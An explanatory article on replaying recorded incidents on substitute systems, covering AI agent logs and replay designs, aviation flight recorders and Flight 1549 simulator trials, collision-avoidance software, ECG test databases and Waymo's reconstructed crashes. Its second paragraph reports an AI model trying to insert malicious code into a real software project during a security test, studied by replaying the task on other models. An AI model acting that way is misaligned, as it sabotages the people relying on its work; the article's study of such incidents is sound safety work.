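# Replaying recorded AI incidents on other AI systems

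## What does it mean to replay an incident on a different AI system?

Replaying an incident means taking the record of something that went wrong with one AI system, putting a different system in the recorded position, and seeing what it does. An *incident* is a recorded event in which a system in use or under test caused harm or came close to it. The *original system* is the one that was running at the time, and the *substitute system* is the one that takes its place in the replay. The replay is meant to show whether the substitute system would have done the same as the original in that position.

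A company whose software has cost a customer money might replay the incident on other vendors' systems before paying to switch. An investigator might do so to learn whether a fault belongs to one product or to most of them. In July 2026, Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, tried to slip malicious code into a real software project during a security test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later resumed the recorded task on several other models at the UK AI Security Institute (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026).

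### How an agent runs, and what its log holds

These systems are mostly agents, meaning AI systems that act as well as talk. An agent is built around a *model*, here a large language model, which takes in text and produces more text. A model alone cannot look up an order or delete a file. The software around it, called the *harness*, gives it instructions, tools and memory, and carries out its actions.

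*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from the instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a *tool call*, a structured request to do something, such as run a command and report the output. The harness carries out the call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole text back. The loop repeats until the model returns a final message, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of calls.

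Codex sends the full history each time, so each prompt is an exact prefix of the next. This makes replay possible, because the prompt from a given moment contains nearly everything the model had to go on, and anyone who has it can give the same text to another model. The *trajectory* is the ordered record of what went into the agent, what it wrote and did, and what came back.

Long tasks complicate this because a model can handle only a limited amount of text at once. This limit is its *context window*, measured in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). When the history grows too long, the harness compacts it. In an early version of Codex, the model summarized the conversation so far, and the harness then replaced the history with this *compaction summary*. A replay that begins late in a long task may therefore have to start from a summary, because that is all the original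 model had by then.

"System" here means the model and the harness together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise notes that any test of an agent tests both. A substitute system might be a new model inside the old harness, or it might be another company's whole product. Even replacing only the model can change the text that the model receives. Codex, for example, ships with instructions written for particular models.

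### The refund example

Suppose a shop uses an agent for customer service, and the log of one bad case has six steps.

1. **Message.** A customer reports that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund.
2. **Lookup.** The agent calls the order-lookup tool with the customer's account number.
3. **Result.** The tool returns two orders: number 4417, a kettle, £40, delivered; and number 4471, a coffee machine, £310, not yet shipped.
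4. **Refund call.** The agent calls the refund tool on order 4471. The tool reports success, which also cancels the shipment.
5. **Confirmation.** The agent tells the customer that the refund for the kettle is on its way.
6. **Complaint.** The next day the customer writes to ask where the coffee machine has gone, and why nobody has refunded the kettle.

A replay needs a *branch point*, the moment in the recording when the substitute system takes over. Here the obvious branch point is between steps 3 and 4. Steps 1 to 3 then form the *prefix*, the part of the recording that the substitute receives before it responds.

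The obvious branch point can be the wrong one. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) discusses a similar support agent and points out that an agent usually decides on a harmful action at an earlier step than the one that carries it out. Suppose the shop's agent had written a note to itself before step 4 saying that order 4471 was the kettle. If the branch point came after that note, the substitute would inherit the mistake. Shah's method looks for the last step at which deciding again can still avoid the harmful action. The branch point must come no later than that step for the substitute to have a real choice.

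The experimenter also has to define what counts as doing "the same". Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, distinguishes several levels at which two runs can agree: the final decision, the set of tools, their order, the arguments passed to them, and the results returned. In the refund case, comparing tool names doesn't show whether an agent refunded the kettle or the coffee machine, because both involve a lookup and then a refund call. Only the order number in the refund call distinguishes them. The closing message is also unreliable, because the agent in the log confirmed a kettle refund that never happened.

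### Why one run settles little

For each token, a language model produces a set of probabilities, and the software draws one token from them. A different draw early in a response can lead to a different tool call, which changes everything after it. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. At zero, the software should always take the most likely token, but in practice hosted models can still give different outputs for the same input. Shah explains that a provider's servers process requests in batches of varying size, which changes the order in which numbers are added, and computer arithmetic on fractions gives slightly different results depending on that order. In Shah's tests, a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed produced exactly the same output each time, but few systems in commercial use run that way.

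Runs of the same model on the same problem can vary a lot. Khatchadourian had Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, handle 50 invented data problems three times each, at the provider's default settings. All three runs reached the same recorded decision on 84% of the problems, but they used the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case, a trade with a negative price, every run ended with the decision to quarantine the record, but only one also called the tool that escalates the problem to a human. If the incident under study had been a failure to escalate, a single replay might or might not have reproduced it.

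So a replay yields an error rate over repeated runs. Say the shop's original agent picks the wrong order in one run out of ten, and the log records that one run. If the shop tries a substitute once from the same prefix and it refunds the kettle, that doesn't show the new agent is safer, because the old agent would also have refunded the kettle nine times out of ten. Even ten clean runs are weak evidence, because an agent that errs one time in ten has about a 35% chance of producing them. Its chance of producing thirty clean runs is about 4%.

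The log cannot show how often the original system would make the error. It records one occurrence, and people are examining it only because the error occurred. Estimating that rate requires a *baseline rerun*, which replays the incident on the original system. Without one, a substitute's 5% error rate cannot be compared with the original's.

### Four kinds of replay

The simplest design is *next-response replay*, in which the experimenter gives the substitute a fixed prefix, collects one response, and stops. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI does this on a large scale. It takes recent conversations, removes the older model's reply, and has a candidate model write a new one. These were ordinary conversations rather than incidents, but the operation is the same. In the refund case, the substitute reads steps 1 to 3, and the experimenter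 notes which order number appears in its next call. Every system gets the same prefix and gives only one response, so the design is easy to run and the results are easy to compare across systems. The results are harder to interpret when the substitute does something preliminary, such as asking the customer to confirm the order number, because it could still make the error one turn later.

*Fixed-input replay* continues past the first response, giving the substitute every recorded input in order. It is an *open-loop replay*, meaning that the recorded inputs stay the same whatever the substitute does (next-response replay is also open-loop, but trivially, since it has no later inputs to change). Every system under comparison gets exactly the same inputs, but those inputs may not fit what the substitute has done. In the refund log, a substitute that correctly refunds the kettle at step 4 will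 still receive the complaint about the missing coffee machine at step 6. From its first different action onward, the substitute receives inputs from a course of events that its own actions would not have produced, and this growing gap is called *divergence*. The same problem affects tool calls. Khatchadourian warns that a canned list of responses is not enough if the agent makes different calls, and that the experiment needs a rule for calls that match nothing in the recording. Fixed-input replay is most suitable when the system's output does not affect the inputs that follow.

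In a *resumed replay*, which is a *closed-loop replay*, the substitute takes over at the branch point and the surroundings react to it. The surroundings can be a sandboxed copy of the real tools or a *tool simulator*, a language model that generates plausible results for the agent's actions without carrying them out. If the substitute refunds order 4417, the simulator returns a result showing a refund on 4417, and the customer has no reason to complain. Järviniemi and colleagues used this method, with a compaction summary as the prefix. The prefix and the rules by which the surroundings respond stay constant, but the inputs after the branch point vary from run to run. The quality of the simulator also affects the result, as do the steps before the branch point, such as the lookup in step 2, which the original agent chose and the substitute did not.

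The last design, the *rebuilt scenario*, recreates the situation without using the recording as an input. The experimenter sets up the shop again, with the same tools, the same refund policy, a cracked kettle and two orders whose numbers are easy to confuse, and runs the substitute from the first message. A second language model can play the customer, which Anthropic says is common in tests of conversational agents. This design is closed-loop from start to finish and holds the least constant of the four. Järviniemi and colleagues also used a similar design, with 100 simulated scenarios that gave models the chance to make the same kind of attack.

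These designs can give different results for the same substitute, and all of the results can be correct. For example, an agent that always asks for the order number before it looks anything up would never face two similar orders in the rebuilt scenario, and it would never err. Resumed from step 3, with both orders already in its history, the same agent might pick the wrong one in three runs out of ten. The rebuilt scenario measures whether the agent ends up having to choose between similar orders, which would matter more to a shop choosing a new agent. The resumed replay measures what the agent does once it has to choose, which would be more useful to someone trying to work out whether the error at step 4 was easy to make.

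### Debugging and benchmarks

Engineers also use "replay" to mean running a recorded case again on the same system to find a bug. Because a model's responses can vary between runs, they usually avoid calling the model again. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that stores each model or tool response under a fingerprint of the request that produced it. When the same request comes up during a replay, the system returns the stored response instead of making a new model call. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder for agent runs with five replay modes. Three execute nothing, and a fourth reruns the recorded program with the stored model responses. Only the fifth, which is still experimental, lets someone substitute a different model response and continue the run from there.

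One of the six recorded failures in *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) involves a refund tool that took the refund amount from the order's identification number. The replay feeds the model's recorded request into the live tool code, so a developer can check that a repaired tool, which now caps refunds, blocks the request that the old one let through. The tests, which used a scripted stand-in for the model, came out as intended in all six cases. This kind of debugging keeps the model's answer fixed and changes the code around it, whereas a replay on a substitute system discards the recorded answer to see how the substitute responds.

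Shah's work lies between the two. It defines one operation that samples a step again from the same model, which helps to locate the step where a run went wrong. Another operation switches to a different model from a chosen step onward, which is in effect a resumed replay.

Benchmark cases are usually invented, while replay cases come from real incidents. Anthropic's guide, for example, includes an invented refund task in which the agent must verify the customer's identity, process a refund of no more than 100, send a confirmation and close the ticket. Whoever writes such a task decides in advance what might go wrong, whereas a real incident can include details the writer might never have thought of, such as two order numbers with a pair of digits swapped. The two categories overlap, though, because the same guide advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures,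 and a rebuilt incident with a pass mark is hard to tell from a benchmark item.

A single replay lacks the breadth of a benchmark. Chawla and Koul planted 192 small faults in their repaired tools, one at a time, and found that 110 of them could not have been caught by any test built from their recordings. The recorded input either never reached the altered code or produced the same decision. A shop that replays its refund log thirty times on a new agent will learn a good deal about how the agent handles orders 4417 and 4471, but nothing about whether it sends refunds to the wrong bank account.

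## What have aviation and heart monitoring learned from replaying recordings?

Investigators and engineers were comparing crews and devices on recorded events long before AI agents kept logs. The most familiar recordings come from the two "black boxes" on an airliner. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed and heading, and the cockpit voice recorder stores sound. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents, says in *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)* that newly built aircraft must by law record at least 88 measurements, or parameters. Many aircraft record far more. A new Boeing 737-800 records over 1,500, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Backgrounder* (2020).

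The voice recorder has four channels. Three record the pilot, the copilot and any other crew, and the fourth picks up alarms, switches and engine noise. Investigators can often work out engine speed from the background sound alone.

### How the list of parameters grew

Regulators developed today's list of required parameters largely by finding out after crashes what data was missing. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) described this history in a 1996 proposal, filed together with its *Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee; New Task* (1995). Early recorders marked six parameters on metal foil. With so little data, investigators could hardly ever establish that windshear (a sudden change in the wind) had caused a crash, and they attributed many accidents to pilot error because they could find no other explanation. Rules in 1987 and 1988 raised the minimum to 11 parameters for older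 designs and 17 for newly built aircraft.

Two Boeing 737 crashes showed that flight recorders still captured too little. In both, the aircraft suddenly rolled and dived almost vertically into the ground. The recorder from the first, at Colorado Springs in 1991, held five parameters, and the one from the second, near Pittsburgh in 1994, held eleven. Neither included the position of the rudder or the pilots' controls, and by 1996 the NTSB had not found the cause of either crash. The recorder from an ATR-72 that crashed in Indiana in October 1994 held 98 parameters. Within hours of receiving it, investigators knew the key events that led to the loss of control, and within days the NTSB issued safety recommendations.

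According to IEEE's *Flight recording*, besides listing the parameters, the current US rule sets the range, resolution and accuracy of each one and requires them to line up in time to within one second.

Cockpit voice recordings have also sometimes been too short. The first recorders kept 30 minutes of sound and later ones kept two hours, with new sound overwriting the old. In 2017 an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway and flew low over two aircraft before climbing away. By the time the airline understood how serious the incident was, the recorder had overwritten the crew's conversation, so the NTSB had no direct evidence of how they had made the mistake. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) requires 25 hours on new aircraft.

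To reconstruct an accident, investigators align all the data to a single clock. A committee listens to the voice recording and writes a transcript, using the time codes on air traffic control tapes to determine when each event happened. Investigators can then use the flight data to animate the aircraft's movements and instrument readings.

The result explains one course of events, which is what the recorders are for. It doesn't show what the aircraft would have done if the crew had turned the other way. To rerun the flight with another crew, investigators also need a simulator that responds to new control movements, and pilots who know no more than the original crew did at the point where the rerun begins. When the NTSB studied US Airways Flight 1549, it had a good simulator, but its pilots knew beforehand what would happen.

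### Flight 1549 and the 35-second delay

In January 2009 an Airbus A320 climbing out of New York's LaGuardia Airport hit a flock of geese and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed it on the Hudson River, and everyone on board survived. That April a team of investigators and pilots went to Airbus's training center in Toulouse to find out whether the aircraft could have glided back to LaGuardia or to nearby Teterboro Airport.

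The NTSB's report on Flight 1549 (2010) describes the trials. The team programmed the simulator with the winds, temperature and weight of the real flight and matched the recorded flight path up to the loss of thrust. From there, the pilots tried to reach a runway. The team discarded five of the 20 runs because of poor data or simulator faults. In eight of the remaining 15, the pilot turned toward an airport immediately and landed safely. Five of seven attempts succeeded on LaGuardia's runway 13, two of six on its runway 22, and one of two at Teterboro.

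These pilots were fully briefed beforehand and knew that both engines would fail and what they would do about it, while the real crew had to work that out. Sullenberger took the controls about 12 seconds after the bird strike and called for the emergency checklist five seconds later. The first officer then spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart engines that could not be restarted, because nothing in the cockpit showed how badly the birds had damaged them. To allow for this delay, the team made one run in which the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning back to runway 13 and did not reach it.

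CBS News still reported in 2010, citing the immediate-turn runs, that the flight could have made it back, "barely", but that the river had been the better choice. Engineers later gave the recorded situation to an automated flight planner and found that the plane could have reached LaGuardia if the approach had begun within about sixteen seconds of the bird strike. Sullenberger took control after twelve seconds, so he would have had about four seconds to understand the problem and choose a runway.

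A single delayed run is weak evidence, for the same reason that a single run of a language model is. But the NTSB's conclusion that the river gave the best chance of survival doesn't depend entirely on that run. Success was far from certain even without the delay, and a direct return to LaGuardia would have taken the aircraft over Manhattan. The trials tested whether the aircraft could reach a runway, and provided little evidence about whether another crew, knowing only what Sullenberger knew, would have tried.

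The same trials included a less famous comparison that was fairer to the captain. Airbus had certified the A320 for water landings on the assumption that it would descend onto the surface at about half a degree, but Flight 1549 came down at 3.4 degrees. When pilots attempted the landing in the simulator, they touched down at between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees in 11 of 12 usable runs. Only an Airbus test pilot using a special technique did better. Here the briefing strengthens the finding, because the pilots knew the target angle and still missed it. The steep touchdown therefore suggests an unrealistic target more than a mistake by the captain.

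### Rerunning near-collisions

Testing airborne collision avoidance comes closer to replaying an incident on a substitute system, because engineers can run several versions of the software on the same encounter. TCAS II, which the United States has required on larger airliners since the end of 1993, tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders. If a collision threatens, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to the pilots to climb or descend. When both aircraft carry the system, the two units coordinate so one crew climbs and the other descends.

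On July 1, 2002, a cargo Boeing 757 and a Tupolev airliner converged over Überlingen in southern Germany. Alerts from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, directed the 757 to descend and the Tupolev to climb, but an air traffic controller had told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they obeyed the controller. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people.

Version 7.0 of the software could reverse its advice when another aircraft moved the wrong way, but not while two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other, according to *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organization. EUROCONTROL lists this flaw as a contributing factor at Überlingen and in a 2001 accident near Yaizu in Japan. MITRE, a US research organization, judged that a reversal might have prevented both. Engineers already knew about the problem. EUROCONTROL's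 *SIR Final Report* (2004) includes a mid-2002 estimate that an aircraft in European airspace would get a late reversal while the other aircraft was moving against its own advisory 4.7 times per million flight hours.

Version 7.1 changed the reversal logic. Rerunning the Überlingen encounter on it would show whether the change worked in that one case, but the new logic might also cause collisions in encounters that the old one handled well. Chludzinski (1999) explains, in a paper on an earlier revision, that engineers need a careful sample because they can't test every possible encounter. The tests of that revision simulated about two million encounters between pairs of aircraft. A run counted as a failure if the aircraft came within 100 feet of each other. Chludzinski compared each run with the same encounter flown without TCAS to separate near-collisions that the system failed to prevent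 from those it created. For version 7.1, MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1 using the FAA Fast-Time Encounter Generator* covers more than eight million encounters derived from recorded US flight tracks.

Real near-collisions are too rare to supply samples of that size, so engineers build an *encounter model*, a statistical description of how aircraft behave when they come close to each other, and draw new encounters from it. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes how they search radar tracks for encounters, extract the relevant variables, and fit a probability distribution that preserves the dependencies among them. One set of US models used nine months of radar tracks covering much of the country. This amounts to rebuilding scenarios on a huge scale, using recordings to determine which ones are likely.

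However, if an aircraft was already carrying TCAS, its recorded track may include the pilot's response to that system's advice. A new system would then be tested against an aircraft that was already moving out of the way. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) removed the effect of this advice wherever a recorded message showed that TCAS had issued it. An agent's log has the same problem because the original system's choices shaped much of what followed.

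### Modeling the pilots

Simulating a collision-avoidance system requires a model of how pilots respond to its advice. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) compares TCAS with its successor, ACAS X, using a pilot model in two parts. The first part uses radar data to supply the flight path the pilot intended. The second models the pilot's response to an advisory, and controls the aircraft's climb or descent while the advisory is active. The rest of the flight path continues as intended. The simulation is closed-loop because it includes both aircraft and their interactions. If one pilot climbs, the system on the other aircraft receives the new altitude and can change its own advice.

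The result can depend on how the simulated pilots behave. In another study, MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran versions 7.0 and 7.1 on the same 500,000 encounters and compared their *risk ratios*, the risk of a near-collision with the system divided by the risk without it. When both pilots followed their advisories, the risk ratios were nearly the same, at 1.61% for version 7.0 and 1.59% for version 7.1. The flaw at Überlingen mattered when one aircraft did not follow its advisory, so an engineer who simulated only pilots who followed their advisories would have concluded that the repair was barely worth making. Studies of radar data have put real pilots' compliance with climb and descend advisories at roughly 40% to 60%, although many of the ignored advisories came when the aircraft were safely apart.

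EUROCONTROL's 2022 comparison of TCAS 7.1 with ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners, used two pilot models, one that responds to advisories in the standard way and one that ignores them. EUROCONTROL tested both systems on the same encounters, equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours, and scored them with measures based on European acceptance criteria from 2015. ACAS Xa's safety advantage was 16% to 24% when pilots followed their advisories and about 47% when one of them did not. It also issued about 60% fewer advisories.

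TCAS did better than ACAS Xa on some measures. It was more effective between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system, and it gave an advisory in 97% of very close encounters, compared with 85% for ACAS Xa. EUROCONTROL considered ACAS Xa acceptable overall but recommended monitoring it in service. European rules accepted both systems by the time of EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025).

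Even with this much care, the percentages hold only for particular test conditions. Holland (2013) found that an earlier version of ACAS X cut collision risk by 59% compared with TCAS. EUROCONTROL's figure comes from different software and different encounters, so the gap between the two doesn't mean that ACAS X got worse.

### Heart monitors and shared recordings

Replaying recordings takes much less machinery for heart monitors than for aviation. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and a monitor's software has to find each beat in it, usually by detecting the *QRS complex*, the sharp spike that accompanies the contraction of the main pumping chambers. Engineers compare algorithms by running them on the same recordings and checking the output against doctors' labels.

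The best-known collection is the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, which *A Survey of Heart Anomaly Detection Using Ambulatory Electrocardiogram (ECG)* calls the first generally available standard test material for arrhythmia detectors. It has 48 half-hour recordings from 47 people. According to *End-to-End Premature Ventricular Contraction Detection Using Deep Neural Networks*, its makers chose them, some at random and some deliberately, from about 4,000 day-long recordings of patients at Beth Israel Hospital in Boston. Two or more cardiologists labeled each recording independently. The American Heart Association (AHA) has a similar database with 80 recordings. *Real time electrocardiogram QRS detection using combined adaptive threshold* used this database for its difficult cases, such as premature beats that software easily misses because they come so soon after the previous beat.

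A US standard, ANSI/AAMI EC57, covers the scoring, and *An Improved Real-Time R-Wave Detection Efficient Algorithm in Exercise ECG Signal Analysis* explains that developers of QRS detectors must report their MIT-BIH results under it. The usual measures are *sensitivity*, the share of real beats that the algorithm finds, and *positive predictivity*, the share of its detections that are real beats. If a recording has 1,000 beats and an algorithm finds 990 and reports five that never happened, its sensitivity is 990/1,000, or 99.0%, and its positive predictivity is 990/995, or 99.5%.

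Algorithms that classify beats also need a common set of labels. *ECG Heartbeat Classification Based on an Improved ResNet-18 Model* shows how 15 types of beat in the database map onto five classes in the AAMI standard. EC57 also emphasizes results for each recording separately, according to *A universal, high‐performance ECG signal processing engine to reduce clinical burden*, which tested one commercial algorithm on over three million beats from five databases. This matters because an algorithm can have a high average score and still fail badly on one patient.

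Open-loop replay is sound for heart monitoring because reading the signal doesn't change it. If an algorithm misses a beat in the third minute, the patient's heart still does the same thing in the fourth. Every algorithm can therefore receive the whole recording, with no divergence to correct for.

That holds only for detection. If a monitor's alarm brings a nurse who treats the patient, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Similarly, engineers can use recordings to test whether a defibrillator's software recognizes a rhythm that calls for a shock. But the shock is meant to change the rhythm, so a recording made without one cannot show what would happen next.

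Shared recordings don't guarantee a fair comparison either. The exercise ECG algorithm scored 99.70% for sensitivity and 99.93% for positive predictivity, while two rivals scored between 99.62% and 99.69%. Its results cover only 47,498 of the roughly 110,000 beats in the database, and with margins this small, it matters whether the rivals were tested on the same beats. The study of premature contractions left out four of the 48 recordings as unsuitable, while the adaptive-threshold study used them all. Because the recordings are public, developers can also tune their algorithms on them, so a high score is weaker evidence that an algorithm will work on new patients.

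### What a fair rerun requires

Heart-rhythm tests rely on agreed inputs and scoring. The inputs must match in what the participants know as well as in what happens to them, and the first Flight 1549 comparison didn't match what the pilots knew. Collision-avoidance tests also need a model of whatever reacts to the system, as would a replay of the shop's refund agent.

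## What does rerunning a recorded crash with a different driver show?

Companies that build driverless cars test their software on real crashes. Engineers rebuild a crash in a simulator, replace one of the human drivers with the software, and run the scene again. This is a replay on a substitute system, in which the original system was a human driver. If the software gets through safely, it can handle the crash as the engineers rebuilt it, so the result depends on how they rebuilt it.

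### From a police report to a simulation

*TRACE* (Salsabil and Elbaum, 2026) describes the whole process for crashes in the database of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Each crash starts as a police report, which state analysts turn into a standard file of 1,000 to 1,500 fields. TRACE extracts the coordinates, the type of collision, the order of events, each vehicle's speed and point of impact, and clues to the vehicles' paths, such as "turning left". It then downloads the road layout from OpenStreetMap, a free public map, and converts it for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. CARLA normally stops vehicles from crossing solid lines or driving against traffic, so the conversion also merges separate lanes into a single road where head-on crashes can happen.

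The file contains little about where the vehicles were in the seconds before the crash, so a language model works backward from the reported speeds, angles and events to a likely starting position for each vehicle. TRACE checks that each position is on the road and that the vehicle faces the right way, and queries the model again if either check fails. It then plots a path from each starting position to the crash site and drives each vehicle along its path. A reconstruction passes if the vehicles collide within five meters of the reported location, hit each other at roughly the reported points, and travel in the reported directions.

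Of 100 randomly chosen crash reports, 52 were converted into simulations in which the vehicles collided. Another 17 were ruled out because the converter can't handle overpasses or tunnels, 18 had incomplete or inconsistent data, and 13 produced simulations in which the vehicles never hit each other. Salsabil and Elbaum did not test any driving software on the 52 simulated crashes, but they published them so that others could.

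The checks mostly cover how the crash ended. But the same impact can result from different movements beforehand, and those movements affect a substitute driver's chances of avoiding the crash. The other vehicle's behavior is also easy to get wrong. According to *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), real drivers tend to brake harder as a collision gets closer, while vehicles in two existing scenario generators mostly accelerated into it.

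### What vehicles record

An event data recorder removes some of the guesswork. It is a small memory in the car that saves a few seconds of data when the airbags fire or the car suffers a sharp impact. The European Union has required one in all new cars since July 2024. US rules don't require manufacturers to fit one, but they specify what a recorder must store if one is fitted, including speed, braking and use of the accelerator. The US minimum for this pre-crash data was five seconds at two readings per second. In December 2024, NHTSA decided to raise it to 20 seconds at ten readings per second for future vehicles. The recorder stores the car's movements, but not the movements of the pedestrian the car hit or the position of the parked van that hid the pedestrian.

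UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, also requires a data storage system for automated driving. It logs the time whenever the automated system switches on or off, prompts the human to take over, or starts an emergency maneuver. Investigators can use the log to establish whether the human or the software was driving, but it doesn't contain enough data to reconstruct the scene. In the United States, NHTSA has required companies since 2021 to report crashes involving automated vehicles, but its order doesn't set a standard for sensor logs.

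Those logs are the best material for a replay, because an automated car tracks everyone around it. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains how Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, used them. When a test driver took over from the software, engineers simulated what the software would have done otherwise, to find out whether it would have crashed. They gave it the recorded sensor data and the car's position and speed just before the takeover, then checked whether the car's simulated path crossed anyone's recorded position. Where it did, they could also simulate the other road user's reaction.

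The engineers ran these replays on the original system, using the software version that had been running in the car. Of the 47 collisions and minor contacts that Waymo reported for 2019, 29 happened only in these simulated replays.

### Shared formats and ranges of values

ASAM, an industry standards body, publishes two file formats that help engineers move a scene from one simulator to another. An OpenDRIVE file describes the road, including its lanes, curves, junctions and signs. An OpenSCENARIO file describes where each vehicle starts, what it does, and the *trigger* for each action. For example, a parked van might pull out when the tested car comes within 30 meters. Tying the trigger to the tested car's position preserves the encounter even if the new driver is slower than the old one. If the van pulled out at a fixed time, a slower driver might see it leave from far away and never be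 in danger.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers the wider method in five standards. ISO 34501 defines the terms, and ISO 34502 sets out a framework for evaluating safety with scenarios. ISO 34503 covers how to describe a system's *operational design domain*, the conditions in which it is meant to drive. ISO 34504 covers categorizing scenarios, and ISO 34505 covers generating test cases from them.

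Engineers also distinguish a *concrete scenario*, which fixes every value, from a *logical scenario*, which gives a range for each value. A reconstructed crash is a concrete scenario. Suppose a car pulls out and stops in front of a driver going 40 mph, or 17.9 meters per second. If the driver reacts after t seconds and then brakes very hard, at 8.3 m/s², stopping takes 17.9t + 17.9²/(2 × 8.3) meters. That is about 37 meters for a driver who reacts in one second and 28 meters for one who reacts in half a second.

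If the reconstruction puts the obstacle 33 meters ahead, the quicker driver stops and the slower one crashes. At 25 meters both crash, and at 40 meters both stop. A single concrete case could therefore make the two drivers look equal or very different, while a logical scenario covering 20 to 50 meters would show at which distances they differ. An error of five meters in the crash location, the maximum allowed in TRACE, could also change the result.

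*An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) describes software that turns a crash description into many scenes, varying the starting positions, speeds and weather but keeping to the facts in the description. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) shows how much such variation can matter, although its scenes don't come from crashes. When Autoware, an open-source driving system, had to merge from a standstill, it sometimes pulled out just as an approaching car reached the merging point, though it could have merged safely by accelerating enough. When it was already moving, it had no such accidents but waited for a much larger gap than it needed. A single scene would have made its driving look either too risky or too cautious, depending on the starting speed.

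### Waymo's fatal crashes in Chandler

The best-known study of this kind is *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo. It started with all 107 fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, a Phoenix suburb where Waymo runs taxis. The researchers obtained records for 92 crashes, and an outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them from police reports, photographs, witness statements and, where available, event data recorders. Waymo then excluded motorcycles, heavy vehicles and vehicles with trailers, which its software doesn't drive, and roads that it had not mapped or that had speed limits above 45 mph. That left 72 crashes and 91 drivers, whom the researchers replaced one at a time.

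Of these drivers, 52 were *initiators* and 39 were *responders*. The initiator made the first unexpected move, such as turning left across the path of an oncoming car, and the responder had to react to it. These labels don't indicate legal fault.

The software doesn't drive like the person it replaces, so it has to be placed in the scene carefully. If the original driver was going 20 mph over the speed limit, software that obeys the limit would reach the intersection later and might avoid the crash only because the other car had already gone. So the researchers calculated where the two cars would have met if neither driver had reacted. They then adjusted the software's start so that, driving normally, it would reach that point at the same moment as the other car. They also started it far enough back that the other car was beyond the range of its sensors.

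From there the software drove as it normally would, while the other car followed its path without braking or swerving. Scanlon and colleagues consider this a conservative choice, because real drivers often try to avoid an imminent crash. When the software replaced someone who had run a red light, the researchers first used an artificial green light to work out the timing, then restored the red light for the test.

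When the software replaced the driver who initiated the crash, it avoided all 52 crashes without braking hard or swerving. It stopped at red lights, waited for gaps in traffic and stayed in its lane. Software that follows the rules won't repeat crashes that people caused by breaking them, so the perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. The software might cause other kinds of crashes, which a set of human crashes doesn't include.

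The responder results are more informative. The software avoided 32 of the 39 crashes (82%) and made four (10%) less severe. In the other three, another vehicle hit the software's car from behind, as in the original crash. In the four less severe crashes, a vehicle turned left across the car's path at the last moment. The benefit varied widely. In one case, the software cut the impact speed from 39 to 13 mph and the estimated risk of serious injury from 11% to 0.7%. In another, it cut the speed only from 43 to 35 mph and the risk from 48% to 37%.

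The researchers ran every case five times and kept the worst result. No case produced a crash in some runs and a safe outcome in others, so these results vary much less between runs than a language model's. But all five runs used the same reconstruction and simulated average sensor performance, so their agreement doesn't show that the reconstruction was accurate.

The comparison is also biased against the original drivers, because the researchers chose only fatal crashes. The drivers' success rate was therefore zero, and a substitute could only match or beat it. The data leave out people who met the same kind of left-turning car and stopped in time, and the shop's refund log has the same flaw.

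### An attentive human for comparison

Police had reported that many of the original drivers were impaired, so outperforming them was an easy test. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues added a harder comparison, a simulated human driver called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". NIEON is always sober and always watching the danger, which no real driver manages all the time.

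The NIEON model starts with an expectation, such as that an oncoming car will wait before turning. When the car starts to turn, evidence against this expectation builds up, and the faster it builds, the sooner the model reacts. Waymo fitted these reaction times to recordings of real driving. People's reaction times depend heavily on the situation, although UN rules on automated lane keeping use a simpler, fixed time. Once the model reacts, its braking builds to 8.3 m/s² in about 0.3 seconds. The researchers also simulated swerves to either side.

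The researchers left out the three rear-end crashes, which the driver in front could not have prevented. In 20 of the remaining 36 responder cases, Waymo's software avoided trouble without an emergency maneuver, for example by slowing early. The researchers compared the two drivers on the other 16, where Waymo's software avoided 12 crashes and NIEON avoided 10. Waymo's software removed 93% of the estimated risk of serious injury, compared with 84% for NIEON.

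Both drivers avoided all seven crashes with pedestrians, cyclists or oncoming vehicles, so the difference in avoided crashes comes from just two of the nine intersection cases, which is weak evidence that the software is the better driver. The injury estimates are somewhat more persuasive. In all six crashes that NIEON failed to avoid, the estimated injury risk was lower with the software, mainly because it reacted earlier. In three of them, NIEON had not begun to brake or swerve before the impact.

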